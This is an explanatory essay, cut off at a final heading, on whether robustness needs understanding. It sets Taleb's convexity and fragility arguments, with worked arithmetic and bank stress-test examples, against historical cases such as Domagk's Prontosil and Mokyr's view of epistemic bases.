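# Does robustness require understanding? Convexity, explanation and the reliability of engineered and learned systems

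## What do robustness, convexity and understanding mean?

Robustness is a system's capacity to keep performing acceptably when conditions, inputs or components differ from those its designers expected. Engineers want it in bridges and reactors, and software developers want it in programs that learn from data, but they disagree about how to get it. Some people hold that designers don't need a theory of how a system works if they can arrange for errors to do little harm and for good results to be kept. The essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2012) defends a version of this view in *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*. Others reply that such arrangements are safe only if somebody knows how the system can fail, since otherwise nobody can be sure that the harm will stay small.

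### Robustness and reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. If a lift motor has a 99% chance of running for a year without failure in a dry shaft at room temperature, its reliability is 0.99 for that period and those conditions. That number does not cover a flooded shaft, and how the motor behaves there is a matter of robustness. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes roughly the same distinction. It ties reliability to "given conditions" and robustness to a variety of circumstances, including uses nobody anticipated at first.

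To call something "robust" and stop there is to leave most of the claim out. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, ask anyone who uses the word to specify four things: what should stay stable (the target), what changes (the modifier), how far it changes (the domain) and how much loss is acceptable (the tolerance). In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D, with tolerance α, if

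d(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures how far apart the two values of T are. The motor's speed might be robust to humidity between 20% and 95%, give or take 5%. On this definition somebody has to choose the domain, and can put into it only changes that they have thought of. NIST's hope for good behaviour in unanticipated uses is therefore hard to turn into a test.

A motor can be highly reliable in dry conditions but fail as soon as it gets wet. Machine learning systems often have the opposite problem: their performance is stable but poor. A program that labels a photograph of a dog "cat", and keeps doing so after every small change to the pixels, is robust around that photograph but wrong every time. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) concludes that evidence of stable answers supports a claim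 of reliability only if those answers are also correct.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the words differently. It studies AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by acting through other software, and treats robustness as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency, predictability and safety. It scores robustness as the agent's success rate under disturbance divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that completes 30% of its tasks with or without disturbance gets a perfect score, because the measure deliberately leaves out skill. Across the 15 models tested, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability as the paper defines it.

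### Convex and concave payoffs

Suppose harm grows as the square of a shock's size. Ten shocks of size 1 then do 10 units of harm, and one shock of size 10 does 100. The total shock is the same in both cases, but it does ten times as much harm when it arrives all at once.

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, argue that for anything fragile that has lasted, harm must grow faster than in proportion to the size of the shock, though not necessarily as its exact square. Close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes shake the planet every day. If each did damage in proportion to its size, the accumulated harm would have brought down houses long ago. If a one-millimetre jump did a proportional fraction of the injury of a thirty-foot fall, walking would kill a person within hours.

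A graph is convex where it curves upward like a cup and concave where it curves downward like a cap. Taleb and West (2023) point out in *Working with Convex Responses* that the same response looks convex if one plots harm as a positive quantity and concave if one plots it as a loss. Squared harm is therefore concave when treated as a payoff, where more is better. Variation lowers a concave payoff on average, because harm grows faster than the shock. It raises a convex payoff on average, because the gain from a favourable change exceeds the loss from an equal unfavourable one. For example, a player might be offered a coin toss that pays +1 or −1, with the right to refuse the result after seeing it. The player collects 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. If the stakes rise to 10, the average rises to 5.

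The general result is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. For a convex function, the average of the outputs is at least as large as the output at the average input. For a concave function it is at most as large. If X is the varying condition, f the function and E the average, then

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]) when f is convex, and E[f(X)] ≤ f(E[X]) when f is concave.

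One shock of size 1 on each of ten days gives an average shock of 1 and an average harm of 1 per day. Nine quiet days and one shock of size 10 give the same average shock but an average harm of 10 per day. The convexity bias is the average payoff over varying conditions minus the payoff at the average condition. Counting harm as a negative payoff, the bias is −9 in the case with the single large shock. It is +½ for the player who can refuse a toss at stakes of 1.

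Biologists meet the same effect under the name "fallacy of the average". Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, takes a hypothetical animal with a metabolic rate of 4.8 watts per kilogram at a steady 26°C. Let its temperature alternate between 21°C at night and 31°C by day. The average is still 26°C, but the average metabolic rate is lower, because the curve bends downward in that region. A swing from 16°C to 36°C lowers it further. To a first approximation,

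average of f(X) ≈ f(average of X) + ½ × curvature × variance,

where the curvature is the second derivative of f at the average condition. A straight line has no curvature, so variation makes no difference to its average. The approximation works well for small swings and can be badly off for large ones. Near the coldest temperature the animal can survive, moreover, its curve bends the other way, and variation would raise the average. Convexity belongs to a stretch of conditions, and a system that gains from variation in one stretch may suffer from it in the next.

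Taleb calls something fragile if variability harms it and antifragile if variability improves it. Taleb and Douady reserve "robust" for payoffs with neither very large losses nor very large gains, which is narrower than the engineer's sense of the word. They require an antifragile payoff to have no exposure to extreme losses, as well as being convex over some range of gains. An extreme loss can mean ruin, from which there is no recovery, so later gains can't offset it, just as a mild night can't help an animal that died of heat at noon.

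### Four things called understanding

An ordinary room thermostat is enough to separate four things that people call understanding.

A control engineer can use a general theory to explain why a device that senses an error and acts against it will settle near a chosen value, and under what conditions it will swing back and forth instead. But the engineer may never have seen this thermostat and may not know what is inside it.

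A repairer who has opened a thermostat can explain how that one system works. A strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, touches a contact and switches on the boiler. The repairer also knows that dirt on the contact will keep the boiler off, and may know all this without knowing any equations from control theory.

The householder knows only how the thermostat responds to tests, such as that turning the dial to 20 warms the house in an hour. The householder may well predict the behaviour of this particular house better than either expert.

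The last sense, an internal model, concerns the device rather than a person. An internal model is structure inside a system, or recoverable from its behaviour, that corresponds to the system's surroundings. For example, some newer thermostats record how long the house takes to warm up and use those times to start the boiler earlier on cold mornings. The stored times correspond to the house even though the designer has never visited it and the householder may not know they exist.

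Most arguments about safety concern designer's understanding, which is a theory, held by people, that explains why the system works and how it can fail. It draws on what the engineer and the repairer know. It has an advantage over the householder's knowledge in cases nobody has tried. On the coldest night in thirty years, the householder is guessing from milder nights, while the repairer can reason from the parts. The repairer can still be wrong, or can have a correct account of the strip and the contact but never have thought about the boiler's fuel line freezing.

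### Risk and uncertainty

In decision theory, risk is a danger with known probabilities, while uncertainty is a danger whose probabilities, or even possible outcomes, are unknown. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, contrasts betting at roulette, which involves risk, with choosing between two dinner parties, which involves uncertainty. Pure risk is rare outside dice, coins and roulette wheels. Elsewhere, people choose to treat the probabilities as known, often for good reason. An engineer may have years of records on how often a valve fails and still be unsure whether that rate applies in a new plant. For some hazards, there was never a meaningful probability. Drivers with better brakes, for example, have been known to drive faster or brake later, and nobody could have assigned that reaction a probability while the brakes were being designed. Hansson sees safety factors, the spare strength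 that engineers build into a structure, as protection against both risk and uncertainty.

A reliability figure describes risk, and it is only as good as the probabilities used to calculate it. The direction of Jensen's inequality is the same for any probabilities with finite averages. Someone who knows that a payoff is convex over the whole range of possible conditions therefore knows that variation will not lower the average, even without knowing how likely each condition is. The size of the benefit does depend on the probabilities. The person also has to know the shape of the payoff. If no test went beyond shocks of size 3, the claim that harm still grows with the square of the shock's size at size 10 needs support from something other than the tests.

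### Neural networks and distribution shift

A learned system gets its behaviour from fitting a model to data, not from rules that a person wrote. Many learned systems are neural networks, which compute numbers from other numbers. For example, a network might take the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray and output a probability of pneumonia. The network does this with layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, applies a nonlinear rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them.

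Training sets the parameters. Developers usually begin with random values and choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. For each parameter, a training algorithm calculates whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the loss. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly and repeats the process many times. Developers keep some examples back for testing because a model's score on the data used to select it tends to be too high, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*.

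In training, "convex" has a different use. A loss function that is convex in the parameters has no shallower valleys where a downhill search could get stuck, which makes training easier. This convexity is unrelated to whether the finished system benefits from varied conditions, and the loss functions of neural networks are generally not convex.

Developers can print out every parameter of a network and still be unable to read off why it produced a given output. They wrote the training procedure, and the procedure found the numbers. No parameter comes with a label, and each output depends on a vast number of them together. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, separates the internal level of weights from the outward behaviour that a user can observe. Interpretability is research that tries to connect the two, by explaining a learned model's behaviour through its internal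 workings. (NIST calls an account of mechanisms "explainability" and keeps "interpretability" for what an output means in the context of the system's purpose.)

Grote and colleagues also report that no widely accepted mathematical theory explains when and why deep networks, those with many layers, do well on new data. Such networks can fit pure noise almost perfectly, and when they do, they fail on the next sample. Developers reliably have only test results, which puts them in much the same position as the householder with the thermostat.

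Test results apply to data like the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a learned system was trained or tested and those in which people use it. Hornischer's example is a model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then deployed at many. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because they were taken in poor light. Sometimes the system causes the shift, as when loan applicants learn which features a credit model scores highly and change their behaviour to match.

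A shift can also expose an existing fault. Hornischer mentions a model that seems to recognise cows perfectly but has learned to associate grass with "cow", and so fails on cows away from pasture. If all the test photographs show cows on grass, the test score is accurate for those photographs but doesn't reveal the fault. Someone who knew that the model relied on grass would have predicted the failure, and someone who knew nothing about its workings could have found it by testing a photograph of a cow on a beach.

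Whether robustness requires understanding is therefore three separate questions. Must designers understand how the system works and how it can fail? Must the system itself model its surroundings? Must users have an explanation before they are justified in relying on it? The answers may differ. A householder can sensibly rely on a thermostat without an explanation of how it works, though perhaps only because a manufacturer or repairer has one.

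## Can a favourable payoff stand in for knowledge?

Taleb's essay is about how people discovered new drugs, machines and recipes. He argues that if failures do little harm and successes can be large, people who don't know what they are looking for can outperform people who do. He credits the payoff for these discoveries, whereas historians of technology tend to credit either luck or directed research, in which scientists start from a theory and work towards a chosen goal.

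### The argument

Taleb concludes that a long run of gains must come from an asymmetry in which failed trials do little harm, successful ones can bring a great deal, and whoever runs the trial may keep or discard the result. Luck alone cannot explain such a run, because a gambler on fair coin tosses loses about as often as he wins. Trying things and learning from mistakes is not enough to explain it either, because some mistakes crash planes and bring down buildings.

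Taleb gives the example of a cook who adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the new recipe if it is better. If it is worse, the cook goes back to the old recipe and loses only a bowl of chickpeas. No chemical equation predicts the taste, and the cook doesn't need one. Taleb calls the right to keep or discard a result "optionality", after the financial option, a contract that lets its holder buy or sell something at a set price but doesn't require it. In a talk at Stanford, *How Things Gain from Disorder*, Taleb (2013) suggested "trial with small error" as a better name for trial and error.

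These steps rule out pure luck and reckless experiment, but not the rival explanation that the gains came from knowing where to look. Taleb argues against that explanation with a simulation and a reading of history.

### What the option is worth

In a note to the essay, Taleb writes the payoff as max(x, 0), where x is the outcome of a trial. The experimenter keeps x when it is positive and takes 0 when it is negative, like the player who could refuse a coin toss, so the payoff is convex.

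Suppose that x follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation s, which measures the spread of the results. Someone who has to accept every result gets 0 on average. Someone who may discard the bad ones gets

E[max(x, 0)] = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.40s.

The convexity bias is therefore 0.40s, so it doubles if the spread doubles. In this sense, a tinkerer, a person who tries things without a theory, gains from uncertainty.

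A planner who knows enough to raise the average result from 0 to m, but must accept every result, gets m on average, however wide the spread. The tinkerer does better as long as m is below 0.40s. If s is 10, the planner's knowledge must add 4 per trial to match the tinkerer.

Taleb's simulation similarly compares convex tinkering, knowledge without convexity, and trial and error with equal gains and harms. The convex tinkerer finishes far ahead. However, Taleb does not state in the essay how much the knowledgeable party knows, and the result depends on that. He claims only that tinkering wins by this much in some "domains", which the arithmetic supports.

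The comparison also ties the planner's hands. In practice people who know something can usually discard their failures too. A person with both advantages gets

m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. With m = 0.2s, this comes to about 0.51s. The option alone yields 0.40s and the knowledge alone 0.20s, so the knowledge still adds 0.11s for someone who already has the option. That is a little over half of what it is worth to someone without one. The option is a partial substitute for knowledge, and a fairly good one in this example.

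The option even protects people whose ideas are wrong. Taleb's *Antifragile*, excerpted in *summary from Book V, Chapter 19* (2021), claims that someone with a convex payoff can guess worse than random and still come out ahead. If m is −0.2s, the experimenter's hunches make the average trial worse than a random one, but the yield is still about 0.31s, more than the planner gets from good hunches without the option.

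All of this assumes that trials are free. If each trial costs c, the experimenter pays c even when throwing away a bad result, so the average yield from tinkering falls to 0.40s − c, which is zero when c is 0.40s.

Suppose someone could tell in advance which trials would repay their cost, and ran only those. At a cost of 0.40s per trial, this person would earn about 0.23s for each idea considered, while the tinkerer would break even. If trials were free, the foresight would be worth nothing, because the tinkerer could try everything and keep the same successes. In this model, then, foresight is worth exactly what it saves on trials that were not worth running. This saving is very small in a kitchen but large in a drug company, since developing an average drug costs about a billion dollars, according to an audience member at Stanford.

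### Cheap, small and short trials

Taleb derives seven rules for research from the argument, and four of them do most of the work.

He advises researchers to cut the cost of each trial because he thinks a better payoff is easier to get than better knowledge. In the model, lowering it from 0.30s to 0.10s triples the tinkerer's average yield, from 0.10s to 0.30s, even though nobody understands anything new.

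He also advises them to divide the budget equally among as many projects as possible. Taleb estimates that one trial in a thousand can bring half of all the gains, and nobody knows beforehand which one. If every trial independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a great success, someone who runs one trial will almost certainly miss, while someone who runs a thousand has a 63% chance of at least one success. Taleb called equal division "optimal" in his draft and "almost always best" in the published essay. Even the weaker claim holds only if a small stake is enough to find out whether an idea works. A thousandth of the budget for a clinical trial might pay for a trial too small to detect anything.

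Commitments should be short. Taleb states that five one-year options in a row are worth far more than a single five-year option, and the model supports this. Suppose each year's result is independent, with mean 0 and spread s. A researcher who can discard each bad year separately gains 5 × 0.40s, or about 2.0s, on average. A researcher who must accept or reject all five years together gains only about 0.89s, because bad years offset good ones and the total has a spread of only √5 × s. Taleb uses this argument against rigid strategic plans, but it is weaker for projects that produce nothing anyone could judge after a year.

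Researchers should also record what fails, and funders should pay for negative results. In the Stanford talk, Taleb makes this part of his definition of the tinkerer, who is rational enough not to run the same trial twice or give up something good once he has found it. So the tinkerer has some knowledge, of the kind the householder has of the thermostat. He knows what happened but not why. This limits what he can learn from a failure, because without some idea of what two trials have in common, he can rule out only the trial that failed.

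### Domagk's dyes

Taleb's best historical example is the first drugs against bacterial infection. He says they followed hundreds of trials in the 1920s, in which researchers such as Gerhard Domagk tested dyes without much understanding of the biology.

Domagk was a German pathologist who joined the chemical company IG Farben in 1927. His decisive experiment took place in December 1932, somewhat later than Taleb has it. Svartz (1939) reports in *Physiology or Medicine 1939* that Domagk's team injected mice with ten times the lethal dose of streptococci from a patient with blood poisoning. An hour and a half later, they gave about half of the mice a red dye, which the company later sold as Prontosil. Four days after the start, all the untreated mice were dead and all the treated ones were alive and well.

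Much of this fits Taleb's argument. Testing a useless dye used up some chemicals and mice, while a useful one could save thousands of lives. The theory of the day would have discouraged the search. According to Svartz, there was a growing view that chemicals could not defeat infections of this type and that serums were the workable treatment. Domagk also did not know why Prontosil worked. Researchers in several countries later found that the effect came mainly from one part of the molecule, the sulphonamide group.

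But Domagk had a reason to choose the dyes he did. The German scientist Paul Ehrlich had already found that certain dyes poison microbes selectively, and EBSCO's *Domagk Discovers That Sulfonamides Can Save Lives* traces Domagk's interest in the related azo dyes to that finding. Ehrlich's method was to start from a chemical with some activity, make variants and test each one, and in 1910 it gave him Salvarsan, a drug for syphilis. For the next twenty years, as *The Discovery of Penicillin* recounts, exhaustive searches found no other type of drug against bacteria. Those searches had the payoff that Taleb recommends, with small losses and an enormous possible gain.

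Domagk's choice of test mattered even more. He believed that a drug should help the immune system, either by strengthening it or by weakening the pathogen, so he insisted on testing in live animals. Science History Institute's *Gerhard Domagk* reports that in 1931 his chemists gave him a compound, KL 695, that did nothing to bacteria in glassware but had a weak effect in infected mice. A laboratory that screened only in glassware would have discarded it. The chemists altered the molecule, and 35 compounds later they had Prontosil.

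The reason for the discrepancy came out later. *What's in a Name?* explains that the body converts Prontosil into sulfanilamide, the active drug against the bacteria. So Domagk was right to use mice, though not for the reason he had in mind.

The formula max(x, 0) assumes that the experimenter can always tell a good result from a bad one. If the experimenter instead judges each result correctly with probability q, whatever its size, the average yield is (2q − 1) × 0.40s. Being right three times in four therefore gives half the full value of the option, while being right half the time gives nothing on average, because the experimenter keeps as many harmful results as useful ones. Domagk didn't need to explain how his drug worked, but he did need a test that could recognise it, and he owed that test to a theory.

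### Steam engines and thermodynamics

Taleb makes the broader historical claim that theory comes out of practice more often than the reverse. He compares academics who think otherwise to people who lecture birds on how to fly and then take credit for the flying.

Steam power looks like a clear example, because engineers built and improved steam engines for over a century before anybody had a sound theory of them. Thomas Newcomen's engine dates from 1712. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published his theory of the work that heat can do in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics came later.

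However, thermodynamics wasn't the only theory involved. In *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1999) points out that the engine depended on earlier discoveries about air. He credits Evangelista Torricelli and Otto von Guericke with establishing that the atmosphere exerts pressure. Others had worked out that steam is evaporated water and leaves a vacuum when it condenses. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder and then condensed, and the weight of the atmosphere drove the piston into the empty space. Newcomen moved among blacksmiths rather than scientists, but the idea had reached him. The engine then led to more science, and the builders of very large steam engines were among the people most interested in Carnot's work.

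Mokyr concedes a lot to Taleb's side when he accepts that the inventions of the British Industrial Revolution owed little directly to what would now count as science. Taleb cites one of Mokyr's books in a note to this rule. They disagree partly over what counts as knowledge. Mokyr includes informal knowledge, such as how a metal behaves when heated or where a machine needs oil. Taleb would call an inventor who knew all of that but no physics a tinkerer, and Mokyr would call the same person knowledgeable.

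The English engineer John Smeaton falls somewhere in between. In the 1750s he ran experiments on water wheels and found that wheels fed from above captured about two thirds of the water's power, while wheels pushed from below captured about one third. He studied how much power the wheels captured and under which conditions, without worrying much about why. The results led him to a design that could replace wheels pushed from below at most of their sites. He worked by trial and error, but he measured carefully and was convinced that the same conditions would produce the same results again.

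Taleb exempts physics from his rule, calling it a "linear" domain, and limits his claim to opaque fields, where people can't see the chain from cause to effect. The exemption makes sense, since there is little point in trying everything when a theory reliably predicts the result. But it is hard to limit to physics, because Taleb counts engineering as opaque, and engineers build engines, bridges and aircraft out of parts that obey physics. For some inventions, the physics had to come first. Mokyr, in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change*, finds it hard to imagine anyone stumbling on nuclear resonance imaging without a clue as to why it worked.

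### Techniques that stop improving

Mokyr's main objection is that techniques have usually been dead ends when people knew only that they worked, because inventors who don't know why something works soon run out of ways to improve it. He calls the knowledge of nature that supports a technique its epistemic base, and these techniques have the smallest possible one.

Mokyr's prime example is smallpox vaccination, which Edward Jenner discovered in 1796 and which became one of the most successful techniques of its kind in history. But nobody could extend it to other diseases until the germ theory, most of a century later, and people who used it wrongly went on having outbreaks until the end of the 1800s. A technique without an explanation can also fail to catch on. Sailors and physicians kept discovering the cure for scurvy and losing it again, even though the Dutch East India Company was growing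 citrus trees at the Cape of Good Hope in the mid-1600s. Ignaz Semmelweis found that fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not explain why. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), written when Mokyr shared the economics prize, suggests that Semmelweis's advice might have had an earlier impact if he had known about the bacteria. Taleb's tinkerer never gives up a good result, but real tinkerers have repeatedly done so, partly because they could not explain it.

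Mokyr puts the point in Taleb's vocabulary, saying that a fixed epistemic base "imposes concavity" on improvement. He means that each further round of effort brings less than the one before, which can happen even if every single trial has a convex payoff. In the model, s shrinks as tinkerers use up the easy improvements and the remaining trials differ less and less from what people already have. If s falls to a quarter of its original value, the option yields 0.10 of the original s instead of 0.40, and a trial that costs 0.10 is no longer worth running. New knowledge can raise s again by opening up new possibilities, as it did with the sulphonamides. Within a few years of Prontosil's publication, the active part of the molecule was known and a British firm had combined it with another chemical to make a drug that worked against pneumonia.

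Knowledge also helps people avoid searches that cannot succeed. No alchemist's trial could have produced gold, but the payoff seemed attractive because lead and charcoal cost little and success would bring unlimited gold. Isaac Newton was among those who tried. By the nineteenth century, chemists knew enough to stop looking. A favourable payoff requires some chance of success, and someone who knows nothing about the subject can't tell whether there is one.

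This resembles an older complaint that Taleb is recommending lottery tickets. Taleb replies that lotteries are overpriced and have a known top prize, while the gains from research have no known limit, which makes research a "free option". This answers the comparison with lotteries, but the same argument would have supported alchemy, since its potential gains had no known limit either.

When asked at Stanford whether discovery is a mix of knowledge and luck, Taleb agreed, and accepted that earlier discoveries help people run better experiments, but maintained that people greatly overstate the role of knowledge. His evidence was that drug research made its biggest advances when people were trying dyes blindly, and has found less since biologists learned about genes and viruses. That pattern has other explanations. Chemists may have found the easy drugs first, and, as Taleb himself remarked,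 each new drug has to be checked for interactions with a growing number of existing ones. Few new drugs also appeared in the twenty years after Salvarsan, before any of the modern biology that he blames.

Taleb's argument is stronger against the view that researchers must start from a theory of what they hope to find. Jenner and Domagk both did without one. Mokyr does not require the theory to be true. People drained swamps because they thought bad air caused malaria, and this worked because it got rid of the mosquitoes.

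### From a discovery to a finished system

A researcher who tests a hundred valve designs and keeps the best has an option, but a plant operator who has installed one of them doesn't. If the valve sticks, the operator gets the full negative x and can't exchange it for 0. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten raised a related objection to Taleb's use of financial options. An option gains value when something else, the underlying share price, fluctuates. In the same way, a research programme gains from variety among its prototypes, but that is no reason to think any one prototype will gain from varied conditions in use.

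Taleb does not claim otherwise. His own example of a concave payoff is a flight, where disturbances cause delays, extra costs and sometimes a crash, but rarely a useful early arrival. The essay's title is therefore broader than its argument. A favourable payoff can stand in for knowledge, if at all, only where people can inspect a result before it hurts anyone.

Some of this carries over to safety. Developers who test many versions and reject the bad ones are using the option, and it protects users to the extent that the tests reveal the faults. But selection can also mislead developers. If a hundred designs are equally safe and their test scores differ only by chance, the top design will score about two and a half standard deviations above the average and be no safer than the rest. Trying more designs raises the winning score, which makes the overestimate larger. Cooks discover at the next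 dinner that a recipe won by luck, but a valve chosen the same way may be in use for years before anyone finds out.

Operators can keep part of the option to discard a system after installation if they can shut it down or go back to an earlier version, and if they notice the trouble in time to act. When the harm is slow, hidden or ruinous, discarding the system comes too late to help. There must also be a reason to believe that the losses are small, and the formula max(x, 0) cannot be that reason because it assumes this from the start.

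When a questioner at Stanford brought up airlines, where errors do serious harm, Taleb said that nobody should experiment with such errors on purpose. Where they can't be avoided, he said, they should stay small relative to the whole system, happen one at a time and lead to improvements. He observed that every plane crash makes later flights safer. But the people on board bear the loss, so the payoff is convex for aviation and not for them.

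For finished systems, Taleb relies on other tools. One is to check how a system responds to what its designers left out. In Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), he proposed asking whether the things missing from a model are likely to help more than they hurt, which leads to his test for fragility. Another is to make builders share the danger. He praises Hammurabi's code, which put a builder to death if a house collapsed and killed its owner. He argues that a builder knows far more than any inspector about weaknesses hidden in the foundations. The rule therefore depends on the builder's understanding, because it gives builders a strong motive to act only on the weaknesses they know about.

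## Can fragility be detected without a model of the system?

In *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, a letter to the journal *Nature*, Taleb told a critical reviewer that finding out whether harm accelerates as the stress grows is enough to measure an item's fragility, without knowing its history or statistics. If he is right, people could find the weaknesses of a bank or a bridge without knowing how it works or how likely a disaster is.

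### Losses beyond a threshold

Taleb and Douady define fragility by what happens to the worst losses when results become more variable. Let X be an uncertain result, such as a company's monthly profit. Choose a central value Ω, such as breaking even, and a threshold K below it, where losses become serious. Then define

s⁻ = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, taken over all x below Ω, and

ξ(K, s⁻) = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, taken over all x below K,

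where p(x) is the probability density of the result x. Both integrals average how far results fall short of Ω. The lower semi-deviation, s⁻, counts every shortfall, and so measures the spread of the lower side of the distribution. The tail loss, ξ, counts only results worse than K and treats all others as zero. Fragility at K is the rate at which the tail loss grows with the spread:

V = ∂ξ(K, s⁻) / ∂s⁻.

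Suppose the company's monthly profits follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of £1 million, and K is a loss of £2 million. Then s⁻ is about £399,000 and ξ about £54,000, so months beyond the threshold account for 14% of the average shortfall. If the standard deviation rises by 10%, s⁻ rises by £40,000 and ξ by £30,000, or 56%. Three quarters of the extra shortfall comes from months beyond the threshold, so V is about 0.75 over this range.

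Which of two investments is more fragile can depend on the loss level K, since one can be more fragile than the other at a moderate loss and much less fragile at an extreme one. The definition also depends most on the probabilities p(x) far from the centre, which are the hardest to estimate because there are few observations there.

### From the tail to the curve

Taleb and Douady get around this by looking at how one quantity responds to another. Let Y = f(X), where X might be economic growth and Y a bank's capital. Assume that f rises with X below the centre, and scale it so that f(Ω) = Ω. Their transfer theorem states that Y is more fragile at the level f(K) than X is at K exactly when

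∫ w(x) f″(x) dx < 0, taken over all x below Ω.

Here f″(x) is the curvature of the response, and w(x) is a weight that depends on K and the distribution of X. If K is far enough into the tail (about 1.6 standard deviations below the centre for a bell curve), w is positive from the extreme up to some point between K and Ω. A response that is concave over that stretch and straight from there to Ω makes the integral negative.

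The size of w depends on the probabilities, but its sign far out in the tail does not, provided that more spread makes every bad level of X more likely. As with Jensen's inequality, the direction of the effect can then be found from the shape of the response without knowing the probabilities. Nearer the centre, w is negative and curvature has the opposite effect, so the rule that fragile means concave applies only to extreme conditions.

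### Three readings and a wrong ruler

To apply the test, choose a stress level x and a step Δ. Find the outcome at x, at x + Δ and at x − Δ, then compare the average of the outer two with the middle one:

H = [f(x + Δ) + f(x − Δ)] / 2 − f(x).

If larger outcomes are better, a clearly negative H indicates fragility, an H near zero indicates a straight response, and a positive H indicates a gain from variation. The signs reverse for an outcome such as debt, where larger is worse.

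Suppose a bank expects results of −2, −5 and −14 if output falls by 4%, 5% and 6%. The first and last results average −8, which is 3 below the middle result, so H is −3 and the exposure is fragile. Compared with a 5% fall, a 6% fall would cost the bank another 9, while a 4% fall would save it only 3. If falls of 4% and 6% are equally likely, H is the convexity bias.

Taleb and Douady give the example of a government that expects 9% unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. These average 312.5 billion, so a forecaster who treats unemployment as fixed understates the expected deficit by 112.5 billion, even if 9% is the right average.

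Taleb and Douady call their test for fragility "model-free" and "probability free". The person running it does not have to choose a probability distribution, and can get a useful answer from a faulty model. They compare such a model to an inaccurate ruler, which can't measure a child's height but can show whether the child is growing.

The arithmetic supports them up to a point. If a model overstates every result by 10, the error cancels out of H. It also cancels if it grows in a straight line, such as 1 at the mildest stress, 2 at the middle and 3 at the worst. A model that doubles every result doubles H but keeps its sign. An error that curves, however, does not cancel. A model that leaves out panic selling in deep recessions may show losses rising in a straight line when the real losses accelerate, and H would then miss the fragility.

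*A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Taleb, Canetti and colleagues, 2012) lists some conditions for the ruler argument to hold. For example, the distribution of losses must have a single peak, and the model's bias must not change sign. Being confident of the second condition requires knowing something about how the model is wrong.

The three readings don't always have to come from a model. Taleb and Douady suggest checking an airport by comparing average travel times when traffic is 10% higher and 10% lower. Taleb and West use the same formula to ask whether two equal doses of a cancer drug work better than a large dose followed by a small one. Researchers can directly measure how cells respond to each dose. On the S-shaped curve that pharmacologists commonly use, uneven doses help on one side of the inflection point but not on the other. Taleb and West make a similar argument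 about fasting, and say that knowing the exact mechanism is helpful but unnecessary. Dose testing is the best case for testing without a theory, because the researcher observes the response and can repeat the measurement.

### Banks and public debt

Regulators cannot put a real bank through three recessions and compare the results, so they use stress tests, which are calculations of how a bank would fare in a bad scenario. A test usually covers only one or two scenarios, and a pass can be falsely reassuring. The bank Dexia, for example, got into financial distress a few days after passing a stress test.

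Taleb, Canetti and three co-authors proposed H as a "second order stress test", in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that does not represent the IMF's own views. They applied it to 12 large US banks. Their main scenario was almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016, which they put at about 4% likely on the historical record of advanced countries. They measured the outcome as Tier 1 capital, a bank's core capital as a percentage of its assets weighted by risk. Then they made total growth over the period 3 points worse and 3 points better. The results for four of the banks, in percentage points of capital, were:

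| Bank | Main scenario | Further change if growth is worse | Further change if growth is better | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 3 | −8.48 | −4.01 | +2.28 | −0.86 |
| Bank 4 | −2.82 | −1.94 | +1.48 | −0.23 |
| Bank 6 | −15.07 | −0.48 | +0.43 | −0.03 |
| Bank 11 | −13.31 | −3.22 | +3.42 | +0.10 |

Bank 6 loses the second most capital of the 12 banks, so an ordinary stress test would single it out, but a somewhat worse recession would hardly hurt it further. Bank 3 ranks seventh in the ordinary test and first on H, because it would lose much more in a worse recession than it would gain in a milder one. Bank 11 appears to benefit slightly from variation. In the model, credit losses shrink a bank's assets, so it needs less capital to support what remains.

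The same paper tested the public debt of seven countries, assuming growth 2 percentage points a year below forecast and then varying it. All seven were fragile. In the most fragile country, growth two mean deviations lower (twice its average distance from the usual rate) added 80.1% of GDP to net debt, while growth higher by the same amount reduced net debt by only 63.1% of GDP. H was 8.5 for that country and 1.1 for the least fragile one.

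Part of this follows from the arithmetic of the debt model. The analysts expressed debt as a share of GDP, and that share rises faster and faster as GDP shrinks. They also kept interest rates fixed when growth fell. The model therefore omits the debt spiral they describe elsewhere in the paper, in which higher debt raises borrowing costs and so leads to still more debt, and no choice of Δ could have detected it.

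The bank model did include some feedback, such as funding costs that rise as capital falls. Taleb and colleagues note that the test can reveal curvature that nobody deliberately built into a model. They say the curvature may be a real feature of the bank or a sign that the model needs work. Telling which requires knowledge of banks. They claim only that H can rank similar institutions by fragility, because the size of the estimated losses may be badly wrong.

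### What the tester has to choose

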